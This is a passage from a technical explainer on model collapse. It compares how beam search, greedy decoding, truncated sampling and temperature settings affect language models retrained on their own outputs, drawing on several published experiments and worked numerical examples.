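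In the nurse example, the argmax error doesn't grow after the first round, and neither calculation explains why such an error would grow. With repetition, many contexts may start just below the point where argmax repeats, and retraining can push them over it.

As a constructed example, suppose that a text can either repeat its last phrase or continue in one particular way, so argmax repeats whenever the probability of repetition is above one half. The model learns this probability exactly for three common kinds of context. In many other, rare contexts, human writers repeat with a probability of 0.48. Each of these is too rare for the model to learn separately, so the model gives it the average probability of the common kinds, which is also 0.48 at first.

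| Context | Share of prompts | Probability of repetition, first model | After one round with argmax outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, kind A | 20% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Common, kind B | 20% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Common, kind C | 20% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| All rare contexts | 40% | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With the first model, argmax repeats in every context of kinds A and B and nowhere else, so 40% of the outputs contain the repetition, compared with 48% of human texts. The loop then adds 1,000 human texts and 4,000 of these outputs to the original 20,000 texts. Because the added outputs always repeat for A and B but never for C, the probabilities change as shown. The average probability over the common kinds rises to 0.51, and argmax now also repeats in all the rare contexts.

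The share of outputs with repetition rises from 40% to 80%, and amplification grows from 8 to 32 percentage points. Pure sampling would have kept the share at 48% in both rounds, apart from chance. The increase would be more damaging in a real text, because the first repetition makes the next one more likely and can start a loop.

The jump depends on how the model generalises. If it learned about the rare contexts only from texts that contain them, the outputs without repetition would lower the probability of repetition there from 0.48 to 0.40, and argmax would still never repeat. The example therefore illustrates a possible mechanism rather than a measured one. Testing it would require tracking the probabilities of the same tokens in the same contexts across retraining rounds.

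## Retraining experiments that compare decoding methods

Two teams have each compared beam search with sampling in a retraining loop. Beam search did worse on most measures in both experiments, but the results for sampling differed. In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, which kept adding human text, results with nucleus sampling changed little from round to round. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, added no new human text, and one of their two models deteriorated badly under every sampling method.

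### Toxicity and quotation marks in GPT-2

Taori and Hashimoto used Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages that range from harmless to very toxic. They split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The loop worked as follows:

1. Train GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, on 20,000 human sentences.
2. Let the model continue 4,000 new prompts with up to 20 tokens each, using either nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 or beam search with ten beams.
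3. Add these texts and 1,000 new human sentences to the training data.
4. Go back to the original GPT-2 and train it on the enlarged dataset, then repeat from step 2.

After 13 rounds the dataset held 85,000 sentences, 52,000 of which (61%) had endings written by a model. Every round started from the original GPT-2, so errors could carry over from one round to the next only through the data. The researchers ran each loop three times.

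The researchers tracked the share of outputs that a separate classifier judged toxic. They also tracked the average number of quotation marks per output, which they used as a simple sign of repetition.

| | First model | After 13 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks, nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks, beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic outputs, nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
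| Toxic outputs, beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Beam search produced 2.1 more quotation marks per output than nucleus sampling before any feedback, and retraining widened the gap to 5.1. More than half of the final gap therefore came from the feedback, whereas in the experiment with photographs of women and men, most of the error was already present in the first model.

The toxicity results are harder to interpret because both methods started 8.5 percentage points below the human data, of which 23% was toxic. This is expected for beam search, since a toxic ending is probably the less likely one for most prompts. But samples from a well-fitted model should have come close to 23%. Either GPT-2 had not learned the toxic endings well, or the nucleus cutoff removed some of the rarer offensive words. Nucleus sampling was stable here only in the sense that its error didn't grow.

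Two opposing effects seem to have kept toxicity level under nucleus sampling. Each batch of outputs made the training data less toxic, but the gap between the model's toxicity and that of its training data also shrank. If 14.5% of the outputs were toxic in every round, 17.8% of the final dataset was toxic. The last model was then only about 3 percentage points below its training data, compared with 8.5 points for the first. Taori and Hashimoto attribute the smaller gap to the larger dataset, from which later models learned the true level of toxicity better. The same calculation for beam search gives a final gap of about 5 points, so its gap shrank less and toxicity fell.

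The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, and with a loop in which people wrote half of the new data. In each case, quotation marks under beam search grew much more than any of the other three quantities. They didn't vary the number of beams, *p* or the output length, and they didn't test pure sampling.

### Why beam search exceeded the bound

For this loop, the theorem on accumulated errors allows an amplification of at most 1.96 times $\delta$ at round 13. Let $h$ be the average number of quotation marks in the human continuations. The first beam search model was off by $2.5 - h$. With this value as $\delta$, the bound on the number of marks at round 13 is

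$$h + 1.96\,(2.5 - h) = 4.9 - 0.96\,h .$$

This is at most 4.9, whatever the human value, but the outputs reached 5.7.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Taori and Hashimoto estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, and a later model can have a larger error.

A rough calculation suggests that beam search's error grew over the course of retraining. Suppose that human continuations contain 0.4 quotation marks on average and that the beam search outputs rose steadily from 2.5 to 5.7. The final training set then averaged about 2.6 marks per continuation, so the last model exceeded its own data by about 3.1, compared with 2.1 for the first model. We would expect this growth if repetitive data push more and more contexts past the point where beam search starts to repeat.

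Taori and Hashimoto attribute the excess to the lack of a calibration guarantee for language models with beam search. The toxicity results stayed within the bound. At round 13, the error was 11.5 points and the bound was 16.7.

### Quotation marks as a measure of repetition

Taori and Hashimoto chose this measure after noticing that repetitive outputs often contained many quotation marks. One of their beam search examples is almost entirely quotation marks and line breaks. With 5.7 marks in at most 20 tokens, an average output would be more than a quarter quotation marks if each were a separate token.

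The count of quotation marks also misses a lot of repetition. One beam search output names the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* twice and is starting a third time when it reaches the token limit, but it has only one quotation mark. Two other outputs, for unrelated prompts, begin a quotation with the same words, "I'm not going to lie". The quotation marks there are ordinary punctuation, and the repetition is between the two outputs. Many prompts also end in the middle of a quotation, so a good continuation has to include a closing quotation mark.

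An average of 5.7 also doesn't show how many outputs are affected. Nearly all outputs could contain five or six marks, or 35% could contain 15 and the rest hardly any.

Because the researchers picked a symptom they had seen in repetitive outputs, their measure may exaggerate the difference between beam search and nucleus sampling. The direction of the difference is not in doubt, though. Kulikov counted repeated four-word sequences directly and found an even larger gap in a single round. How fast other kinds of repetition grow when a model is retrained is still uncertain.

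### Six decoding methods without new human text

Drayson and colleagues used broader measures and much longer outputs. They trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), a newer model from Hugging Face, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 512-token pieces, gave the model the first half of each piece, and had it generate the second half. These outputs replaced the human-written second halves in the next training set. They repeated this nine times, starting from the original pretrained model each time.

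They compared greedy decoding, beam search with five beams, pure sampling, sampling at temperature 0.9, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95, and top-*k* sampling with *k* = 50, which draws from the 50 most probable tokens. Perplexity and accuracy measure how well a model predicts human articles it has not seen. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is right. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, runs from 0 to 100 here.

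Diversity is meant to be high when a text rarely repeats sequences of two, three or four tokens. However, the formula in the paper appears to be inverted:

$$D = \prod_{n=2}^{4}\left(1 - \frac{\text{unique sequences of } n \text{ tokens}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ tokens}}\right).$$

Text with no repetition would score 0 by this formula, but the paper reports 88.8 out of 100 for human text and 1.0 for greedy decoding. The scores make sense if the researchers multiplied the shares of unique sequences without subtracting them from 1. Human text would then have about 96% unique sequences at each length, and text from greedy decoding about 21%.

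The first GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 29.3 and an accuracy of 38.7%. The table shows the last model's values and, for the other two measures, the change from the first model to the last.

| GPT-2 | Perplexity | Accuracy | Diversity | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 82.7 | 34.9% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 35.2% | 16.8 → 10.9 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 32.5% | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
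| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 34.5% | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 |
| Top-*k* sampling | 48.4 | 33.1% | 84.6 → 70.2 | 95.2 → 70.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49.0 | 32.7% | 92.3 → 86.7 | 91.0 → 57.4 |

SmolLM2 started with a perplexity of 13.4 and an accuracy of 47.9%.

| SmolLM2 | Perplexity | Accuracy | Diversity | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 90.2 | 44.0% | 7.0 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
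| Beam search | 88.9 | 44.0% | 6.8 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
| Pure sampling | 14.8 | 46.8% | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 23.7 | 46.4% | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
| Top-*k* sampling | 19.0 | 46.4% | 82.6 → 57.4 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
| Nucleus sampling | 21.8 | 46.6% | 87.4 → 47.4 | 94.4 → 67.4 |

Greedy decoding and beam search led to the highest perplexity with both models. With these methods, the models deteriorated mostly in the early generations and then levelled off, while with the sampling methods they deteriorated at a roughly constant rate.

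With SmolLM2, beam search outputs were already 82 points less diverse than human text in the first generation, so they had little diversity left to lose. Their diversity fell by only 4 points, but this small drop doesn't show that beam search is more stable. Under nucleus sampling, diversity started within 2 points of human text, fell by 40 points, and ended 41 points away.

### Accuracy and perplexity can disagree

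GPT-2 predicted the next token more accurately after training on beam search outputs (35.2%) than after training on pure samples (32.5%), although its perplexity was much worse. The weather example shows how this can happen. Suppose human forecasts read "dry" 60% of the time, "wet" 30% and "windy" 10%, and a model trained on greedy outputs gives these words probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its most probable word is still "dry", so its accuracy is still 60%. But it gives the correct word a probability of only 0.01 in the other 40% of forecasts, which raises its perplexity to 6.4, compared with 2.5 for a perfect model.

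Training on outputs near the mode can preserve a model's first choice while destroying its estimates for everything else. If a developer needs only the first choice, beam search may be the less harmful source of training data for a model like GPT-2, but with SmolLM2, pure sampling was better on both measures.

### Why pure sampling suited only one of the models

Pure sampling gave the best final results for SmolLM2, but with GPT-2 it led to the highest perplexity of any sampling method and a MAUVE score of only 7.2. GPT-2's last outputs had very little repetition and scored −10 on a readability scale, compared with 50 for the human articles. Drayson and colleagues describe such text as incoherent.

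A likely reason appears in the first generation, where SmolLM2's samples had a diversity of 90.8, close to the human 88.8, while GPT-2's were already too varied at 94.9. This fits the unreliable tail that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. Each new GPT-2 model learned from text with too many improbable tokens and then added more. The comparison can't isolate the cause because it covers only two models, which differ in size, training data and design. But the results are consistent with the premise that sampling preserves the statistics of the data only if the model has learned them well.

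Truncation helped GPT-2 and hurt SmolLM2 because GPT-2 had a larger tail of unlikely tokens to remove. Nucleus sampling with GPT-2 ended with a MAUVE score 50 points above that of pure sampling. SmolLM2 needed less correction, so nine rounds of truncation mostly removed variety that belonged in the text.

The researchers also looked at how predictable the outputs were to the first model when a third of the training data in the loop was human-written. GPT-2's outputs became more predictable over the generations with top-*k* sampling and less predictable with pure sampling. Sampling methods can therefore shift outputs in opposite directions, and a measure that gives higher scores to more varied text would not detect the deterioration under pure sampling.

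In another version of the loop, each training set was one-third original human texts and two-thirds outputs from the latest and earlier models. The table compares this version's final perplexity with that of the fully synthetic loop.

| | Model outputs only | One third human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 58.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2, top-*k* sampling | 48.4 | 31.3 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 23.7 | 14.0 |
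| SmolLM2, top-*k* sampling | 19.0 | 14.0 |

Human text prevented most of the rise, even with the worst sampling method for each model. The mixed training sets were also 50% larger, which may have helped. Drayson and colleagues left out beam search at this stage because they considered its collapse unrealistic, so their results don't show how much human text would have helped with beam search.

### The best-known collapse result used beam search

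They included beam search partly because of an influential earlier experiment. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. Model collapse is when models trained on the outputs of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data, beginning with rare events. The paper's language experiment generated all of its training data by beam search with five beams.

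The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2. The model then continued every block of 64 tokens with another 64, and these outputs formed the next training set. The first model had a mean perplexity of 34 on human text. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations used no original data. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for ten passes instead of five, performance declined only slightly.

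Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the paper rise at first, then fall back and settle at 12.5% to 50% above their starting value. Like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, they also consider a replacing loop unrealistic.

Shumailov and colleagues support their claim with mathematical models in which each generation learns from samples drawn directly from the previous one. In the simplest of these models, rare outcomes vanish only because a finite sample can miss them by chance, so a larger sample slows the loss. Beam search leaves out rare outcomes no matter how many texts it generates. Because the language experiment used beam search, it can't separate this effect from chance losses in sampling.

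Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was causing the collapse. By the ninth generation, one of their models answered a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. They reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, and they concluded that the models were at least as prone to collapse as before.

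This shows that suppressing repeated words doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't test sampling, because beam search with a penalty still looks for the highest-scoring text, only with altered scores. Such a strong penalty probably also discourages words like "the", which any normal text has to repeat, so the models then learned from text that was unnatural in a different way.

Drayson and colleagues came closer to the missing test by using the same articles and number of beams. Over nine generations, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 49 points with beam search, 29 with pure sampling and 20 with nucleus sampling. For SmolLM2, the increases were 76, 1 and 8 points. Beam search may therefore have caused a large part of the collapse in the OPT experiment, but how much is uncertain because OPT-125m is a different model and produced shorter outputs. GPT-2's perplexity also rose with sampling, so sampling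 alone wouldn't necessarily have prevented the collapse.

### What the designs have in common and where they differ

| | Taori and Hashimoto | Drayson and colleagues | Shumailov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-2 small, medium and large | GPT-2 small, SmolLM2 | OPT-125m |
| Output length | Up to 20 tokens | 256 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Loop | Accumulating | Replacing | Replacing |
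| Human text added each round | 20% or 50% of new data | None in the main comparison | None, or 10% of the original data |
| Beam search | 10 beams | 5 beams | 5 beams |
| Sampling | Nucleus (*p* = 0.9) | Pure, temperature, top-*k*, nucleus (*p* = 0.95) | None |

Nucleus sampling outperformed beam search in both kinds of loop, with short and long outputs, and with four different models, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to one particular setup. But all of these models are tiny by today's standards, and all of the experiments further trained an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

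Nucleus sampling gave nearly constant results in Taori and Hashimoto's loop but not in the harsher one. This is expected from the theorem, which, for the same error per round, allows a total error of up to 1.96 times $\delta$ after 13 rounds of their loop, but 10 times $\delta$ after nine rounds of a loop that replaces all the training data. Longer outputs also give each model more opportunities for error.

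Neither team tested both beam search and pure sampling in the same retraining loop with accumulated data, although this would be the most direct test of the calibration argument. The guarantee strictly applies to pure sampling, and most developers keep their old data.

### Later comparisons among sampling methods

More recent work mostly compares different sampling settings. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperatures and small values of *p* or *k* among the causes of collapse, because they remove rare events from the text the next model trains on.

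The choice of decoding method has a small effect even after a single round of training. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports how well small models predicted text after training on synthetic data generated with different sampling methods.

| Source of the synthetic text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 24.46 |
| Sampling without truncation | 23.56 |
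| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 200 | 23.65 |
| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 100 | 23.81 |
| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 50 | 23.88 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 23.88 |

Every kind of synthetic text improved on the baseline, and the benefit shrank as truncation became stronger. The largest difference between the methods was 0.32, about three times the stated uncertainty of each value. Truncation made almost no difference on a grammar test.

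Sampling at temperature 1 does not always produce the text closest to human writing, though. In Proskurina and colleagues' biography experiment, continuations generated at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 were closer in meaning to the human ones than those generated at 1.2. At 0.3 and 0.6, the continuations stayed closer to the opening words than human continuations did. The retraining loop always used 0.9, so the experiment did not test how other temperatures affect repeated retraining. A temperature that looks best in one round could still narrow the data over many. In Drayson and colleagues' experiment, temperature 0.9 began with a diversity score close to that of human text but ended with the most repetitive outputs of any sampling method.

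## What sampling loses over generations

Even when a model learns its data perfectly, pure sampling preserves the data's statistics only on average over many retraining runs. A single run drifts by chance, and if each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs, the run can eventually lose every variant but one. Truncation and temperature speed up these losses because they shift the outputs in the same direction every round. Reusing the same random numbers in every generation has a similar effect, even though each output on its own looks like an ordinary sample.

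### How chance removes variety

Suppose a loop starts with 100 weather forecasts, of which 60 are "dry", 30 "wet" and 10 "windy". The model learns these shares exactly, then writes 100 new forecasts by pure sampling to replace the old ones. On average 10 are "windy", but a single run typically produces between 7 and 13. If it produces 13, the next model gives "windy" a probability of 0.13, and the share has no tendency to return to 0.10.

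Let $x$ be a word's share of the texts and $N$ the number of texts per round. The share in the next round, $x'$, has mean $x$ and variance $x(1-x)/N$. The product $x(1-x)$ is a convenient measure of variation, since it is largest when half of the texts contain the word and zero when all or none do. Its expected value after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[x'(1-x')] = x - \left(x^2 + \frac{x(1-x)}{N}\right) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) x(1-x) .$$

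When a model is retrained on $N = 100$ of its own samples each round, its outputs lose 1% of their variation per round on average, so $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, is left after 100 rounds. With $N = 1{,}000$, 90% is left after 100 rounds.

Rare words disappear much sooner than common ones. A word that occurs in one of the 100 training texts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 texts sampled from the model. If the retrained model learns the word frequencies exactly, it gives an absent word a probability of zero, so the loss is permanent.

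Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that such a loop with two possible outcomes settles permanently only when one outcome has taken over completely. Because the expected share of each outcome never changes, each takes over with a probability equal to its original share. The same holds for three outcomes, so the weather loop ends with only "dry" in 60% of runs, only "wet" in 30%, and only "windy" in 10%. This takes about 140 rounds on average.

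Pure sampling therefore ends with a single repeated output, as greedy decoding does, but it takes much longer and the output isn't always the mode. Averaging amplification over runs, as the theorem on calibration errors does, hides this loss. Across many runs the outputs are still 60% "dry", 30% "wet" and 10% "windy", although each run has kept only one of the three.

The same thing happens to continuous quantities. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a replacing loop that repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve keeps narrowing, and its centre drifts away from the true mean. They point out that the drift, rather than the narrowing, makes the average error grow without limit.

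Biologists call this process genetic drift, and Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, proposes it as a baseline for explaining how languages change. In the simplest version, a speaker remembers $N$ wordings that people have used for a certain meaning, repeats one at random, and overwrites another memory with it. Eventually only one wording survives. If speakers occasionally produce a different wording from the one they picked, several can survive indefinitely.

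Language models have a similar safeguard because they give every token a probability above zero, so a word that has vanished from the training data can return. But its probability then depends on how the model generalises from other words rather than on how often people used it.

### Why keeping the old data limits the drift

In an accumulating loop, each new batch is a smaller part of the training data than the last. If every batch has the same size as the original data, batch $t$ makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the total, so its chance error moves the overall share by only $1/(t+1)$ of that error. The expected variation then shrinks in round $t$ by a factor of

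$$1 - \frac{1}{N(t+1)^2} .$$

These factors approach 1 so quickly that, with $N = 100$, about 99.4% of the variation remains no matter how long the loop runs. The share of "windy" still drifts but typically ends within 2 or 3 percentage points of the original 10%. The ten human forecasts that contain the word also stay in the data.

This helps explain why Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw errors grow only in the replacing loop. *Context Collapse* (2026) confirms the contrast for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With probability one, the error grows without limit when data are replaced but not when they accumulate. For the accumulating case, Gerstgrasser and colleagues had analysed only the average error, which can differ from the error in a single run.

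Their experiments used only text sampled from models, and they left deterministic generation for future work. Accumulating data wouldn't have the same effect with deterministic generation, because greedy decoding repeats the same error in every batch, while sampling's random errors partly cancel out.

Researchers disagree about how well accumulating data protects against collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), it prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which the error levels off even if each model trains on only a subsample of the accumulated data, and another in which collapse persists despite mixing real and synthetic data.

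Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. One of their examples is an image generator that Alemohammad and colleagues trained on accumulating data. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Both descriptions are accurate, since accumulating data can limit the damage without preventing it.

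### The learner's own leanings

Unlike chance, a learner usually pushes changes in a particular direction. Linguists have studied the consequences under the name iterated learning, which Kirby (2017) describes in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* as learning a behaviour from others who learned it in the same way.

In simulations since the late 1990s, artificial learners began with random pairings of signals and meanings. After many generations, the signals had acquired reusable parts, like the two words in "cyan pentagon". Each learner heard only a sample of the language. A regular pattern could survive this because learners could extend it to meanings they had not heard, but an arbitrary pairing was lost as soon as one learner did not hear it. Retraining thus replaced the original language with one that was easier to learn.

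Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, give an exact account of this for idealised learners. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible language before hearing any examples. After hearing examples $d$, the learner calculates the probability of each language $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\, P(h) .$$

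A sampling learner then picks a language at random according to these probabilities, while a maximising learner picks the most probable one. In both cases, the learner produces the examples that the next learner learns from.

Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages. Each has one word, "Gavagai", which speakers use for some objects and not for others. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives language 1 a probability of 0.6. Each learner hears about a single object. If the languages agree on that object, the example is uninformative. A sampling learner then adopts language 1 with probability 0.6, while a maximising learner always does.

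| | Sampling learners | Maximising learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch from language 2 to language 1 | 36% | 52.5% |
| Switch from language 1 to language 2 | 24% | 2.5% |
| Long-run share of language 1 | 60% | 95% |

When learners sample, each language's long-run share equals its prior probability, because the prior influences every learner while the first speaker's language enters the chain only once. Here each learner reduces the first speaker's remaining influence by 60%, so about 1% is left after five learners. If learners hear more examples, this influence fades more slowly, but the long-run share is the same.

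The result requires several conditions:

- All learners have the same prior.
- They know exactly how each language produces examples, including how often speakers make mistakes.
- Each learner hears examples from only one predecessor.
- The chain can get from any language to any other. If the two languages agreed on nothing and speakers never made mistakes, every learner would adopt the first speaker's language.

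For maximising learners, language 1's long-run share in this example is 95% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so a prior of 0.51 is enough to make it almost universal. However, maximising doesn't always exaggerate the prior. If the languages agreed on only a tenth of all objects and the prior were 0.9, the long-run share would be 76%.

These two kinds of learner choose a language differently, but both then speak by sampling. For a language model, the corresponding choice happens in training, which selects one set of weights. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual training method for neural networks can be interpreted as a form of maximising. Repeated retraining could therefore exaggerate a model's biases even if it generates every text by pure sampling, and beam search would add a second maximisation. This is only a likely direction, because neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian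 learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) points out.

Zhu and Griffiths built such chains without any retraining. They told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. A program then drew ten new flips, using the predicted share as the probability of heads, and the process continued for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. Most of the final predictions were close to no heads or all heads, which they took to be GPT-4's prior about coins.

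Cui and Yu offer another explanation, called drift. If a model repeats the share of heads it has seen, chance alone will drive the chain to no heads or all heads. To distinguish drift from sampling, they varied the starting number of heads, which affects the outcome of drift but not that of sampling learners. With GPT-4o mini, the final predictions depended on the starting number, as drift implies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the chains ended with the same distribution from any start. All three models ran at temperature 1, the usual setting for pure sampling, so that setting doesn't determine which process dominates.

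### Cutting the tail again in every round

Nucleus sampling removes the least probable tokens at each step, and sampling from a model trained on the resulting text removes the least probable of those that remain. Suppose 100 words are equally probable at some point in a text, and each model trains only on the previous model's outputs and learns their distribution exactly. With *p* = 0.9, the first round keeps 90 words. Each now has a probability of 1/90, so 81 are enough to reach 0.9 in the second round.

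| | Words after 1 round | After 9 rounds | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling, unlimited data | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 95 | 67 | 19 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 90 | 41 | 9 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.8 | 80 | 16 | 4 |

Nucleus sampling stops removing words over repeated retraining when every remaining word has a probability above $1-p$, because the total would fall below *p* without any one of them. At *p* = 0.9, each remaining word must have a probability above 0.1, so at most 9 can remain. Generating more text in each round doesn't reduce these losses, although it does reduce losses due to chance.

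In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) tested repeated truncation with GPT-2. In each of nine generations, the model generated a new training set and was then trained further on it, with five runs per setting. For a fair comparison, all the models generated their test samples with the same decoding rule. The table shows how the number of different words changed in samples of equal length, and how much perplexity rose on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which was not in the training data.

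| Method used to write the training text | Different words | Perplexity, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling | −43% | 3.8 times |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.8 | −95% | 22.4 times |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.6 | −95% | 11.6 times |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.4 | −92% | 8.1 times |

Truncation did far more harm than pure sampling, but perplexity rose less at the strongest truncation settings than at *p* = 0.8. This may be because very repetitive text leaves a model little new to learn after the first rounds, so the damage levels off early. Drayson and colleagues saw it level off in this way with beam search and greedy decoding.

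The losses under pure sampling are easy to miss in short passages. The vocabulary shrank by 43% as rare words disappeared from the collection, but the share of distinct words within stretches of 100 words rose from 75% to 84%. This share rose because common words became less dominant, with "the" falling from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words.

Srivastava repeated the comparison between pure sampling and *p* = 0.8 in ten settings, with models for English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation, and by a factor of at most 4.7 with pure sampling. By contrast, Drayson and colleagues found that nucleus sampling did less damage to GPT-2 than pure sampling, but they used *p* = 0.95. That threshold mostly removes GPT-2's unreliable tail, whereas *p* = 0.8 also removes many good words.

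In a separate English experiment, Srivastava started from a version of GPT-2 that had already trained on human books. Perplexity rose from 50 to 2,189 at *p* = 0.8, a factor of 43.5. With *p* = 0.95 and 10% human text in each training set, it rose only to 82, a factor of 1.6. This was the best of the four methods tested; the other two were *p* = 0.95 without human text and pure sampling. Because the human text was added to the model's own output, the models that received it also trained for more steps, which may explain part of the benefit.

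### Temperatures above and below 1

Temperature has a similar repeated effect. If two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so after $t$ rounds of a replacing loop they are

$$1.5^{\,(1/T)^t} .$$

At temperature 0.9, the share of the more common word rises from 60% to 61% after one round, 74% after nine and 97% after 20. At temperature 1.1, it falls towards 50%.

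Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove that an accumulating loop has the same long-run behaviour if the model fits its data closely. They write the change from one round to the next as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\tau(\theta_k) - \theta_k + \text{noise}\Big),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the distribution of the data when they contain $k$ texts, and $\tau$ is the effect of temperature. The outcome depends on $T$:

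- Below 1, most outputs die out, and in the limit of a perfect fit a single one remains.
- Above 1, some outputs may still die out, and the rest become about equally common.
- At exactly 1, $\tau(\theta_k) = \theta_k$ and only the noise remains. If the model's fitting errors are also random from round to round, the total drift is finite, and a larger initial dataset makes it smaller.

Marchi and colleagues compare the third case to a machine that is only just stable, because a small but persistent error is enough to push it away from its starting point. Their theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds, which an accumulating loop approaches very slowly. At temperature 0.9, the rise from 60% to 70% takes seven rounds in a replacing loop, but more than 1,200 if developers keep all the data and add batches as large as the original dataset.

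Human data prevents the degeneration only if there is enough of it. In the example at temperature 0.9, if people write one in five of the new texts, the share of the more common word settles at about 67%.

In Srivastava's experiment with GPT-2, after nine generations without truncation, the number of different words had fallen by 87% at temperature 0.9 and risen by 85% at temperature 1.1. Perplexity had increased about eightfold in both cases, compared with 3.8-fold at temperature 1. By interpolation, the vocabulary would have kept its size at a temperature of about 1.04 and the most common word would have kept its share at about 0.93, so no single temperature would have preserved both.

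Raising the temperature didn't repair the effects of truncation either. With *p* = 0.8 and temperature 1.25, the models used 18% more distinct words than at the start, but perplexity was still 14 times as high. Of the 15 combinations of temperature and *p* in the main experiment, pure sampling had the smallest rise in perplexity.

### When the random draws repeat

So far, each sample has used new random numbers. Whether this holds in practice depends on the software that runs the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, examined vLLM, a widely used program for this purpose. To choose a token, vLLM draws a positive random number $q_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and outputs

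$$\arg\max_v \frac{p_v}{q_v} ,$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability. The numbers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes small values more common than large ones. It follows from the properties of this distribution that each token has the largest ratio with probability exactly $p_v$.

In the weather example, suppose the draws are 1.2 for "dry", 0.9 for "wet" and 0.1 for "windy". The ratios are 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the output is "windy". If each forecast used new draws, about 10% of forecasts would be "windy".

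A random number generator starts from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If a user gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same draws for every prompt. With the draws above, all 1,000 forecasts would read "windy". The rule is then deterministic, because with fixed $q_v$ the output depends only on the model's probabilities. It works like greedy decoding with a fixed advantage for some words.

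Different prompts lead to different probabilities, so shared draws don't make all outputs identical. Liu and Han calculate how often a token wins if its own draw is $x$ in every prompt, averaging over the draws of the other tokens:

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p} .$$

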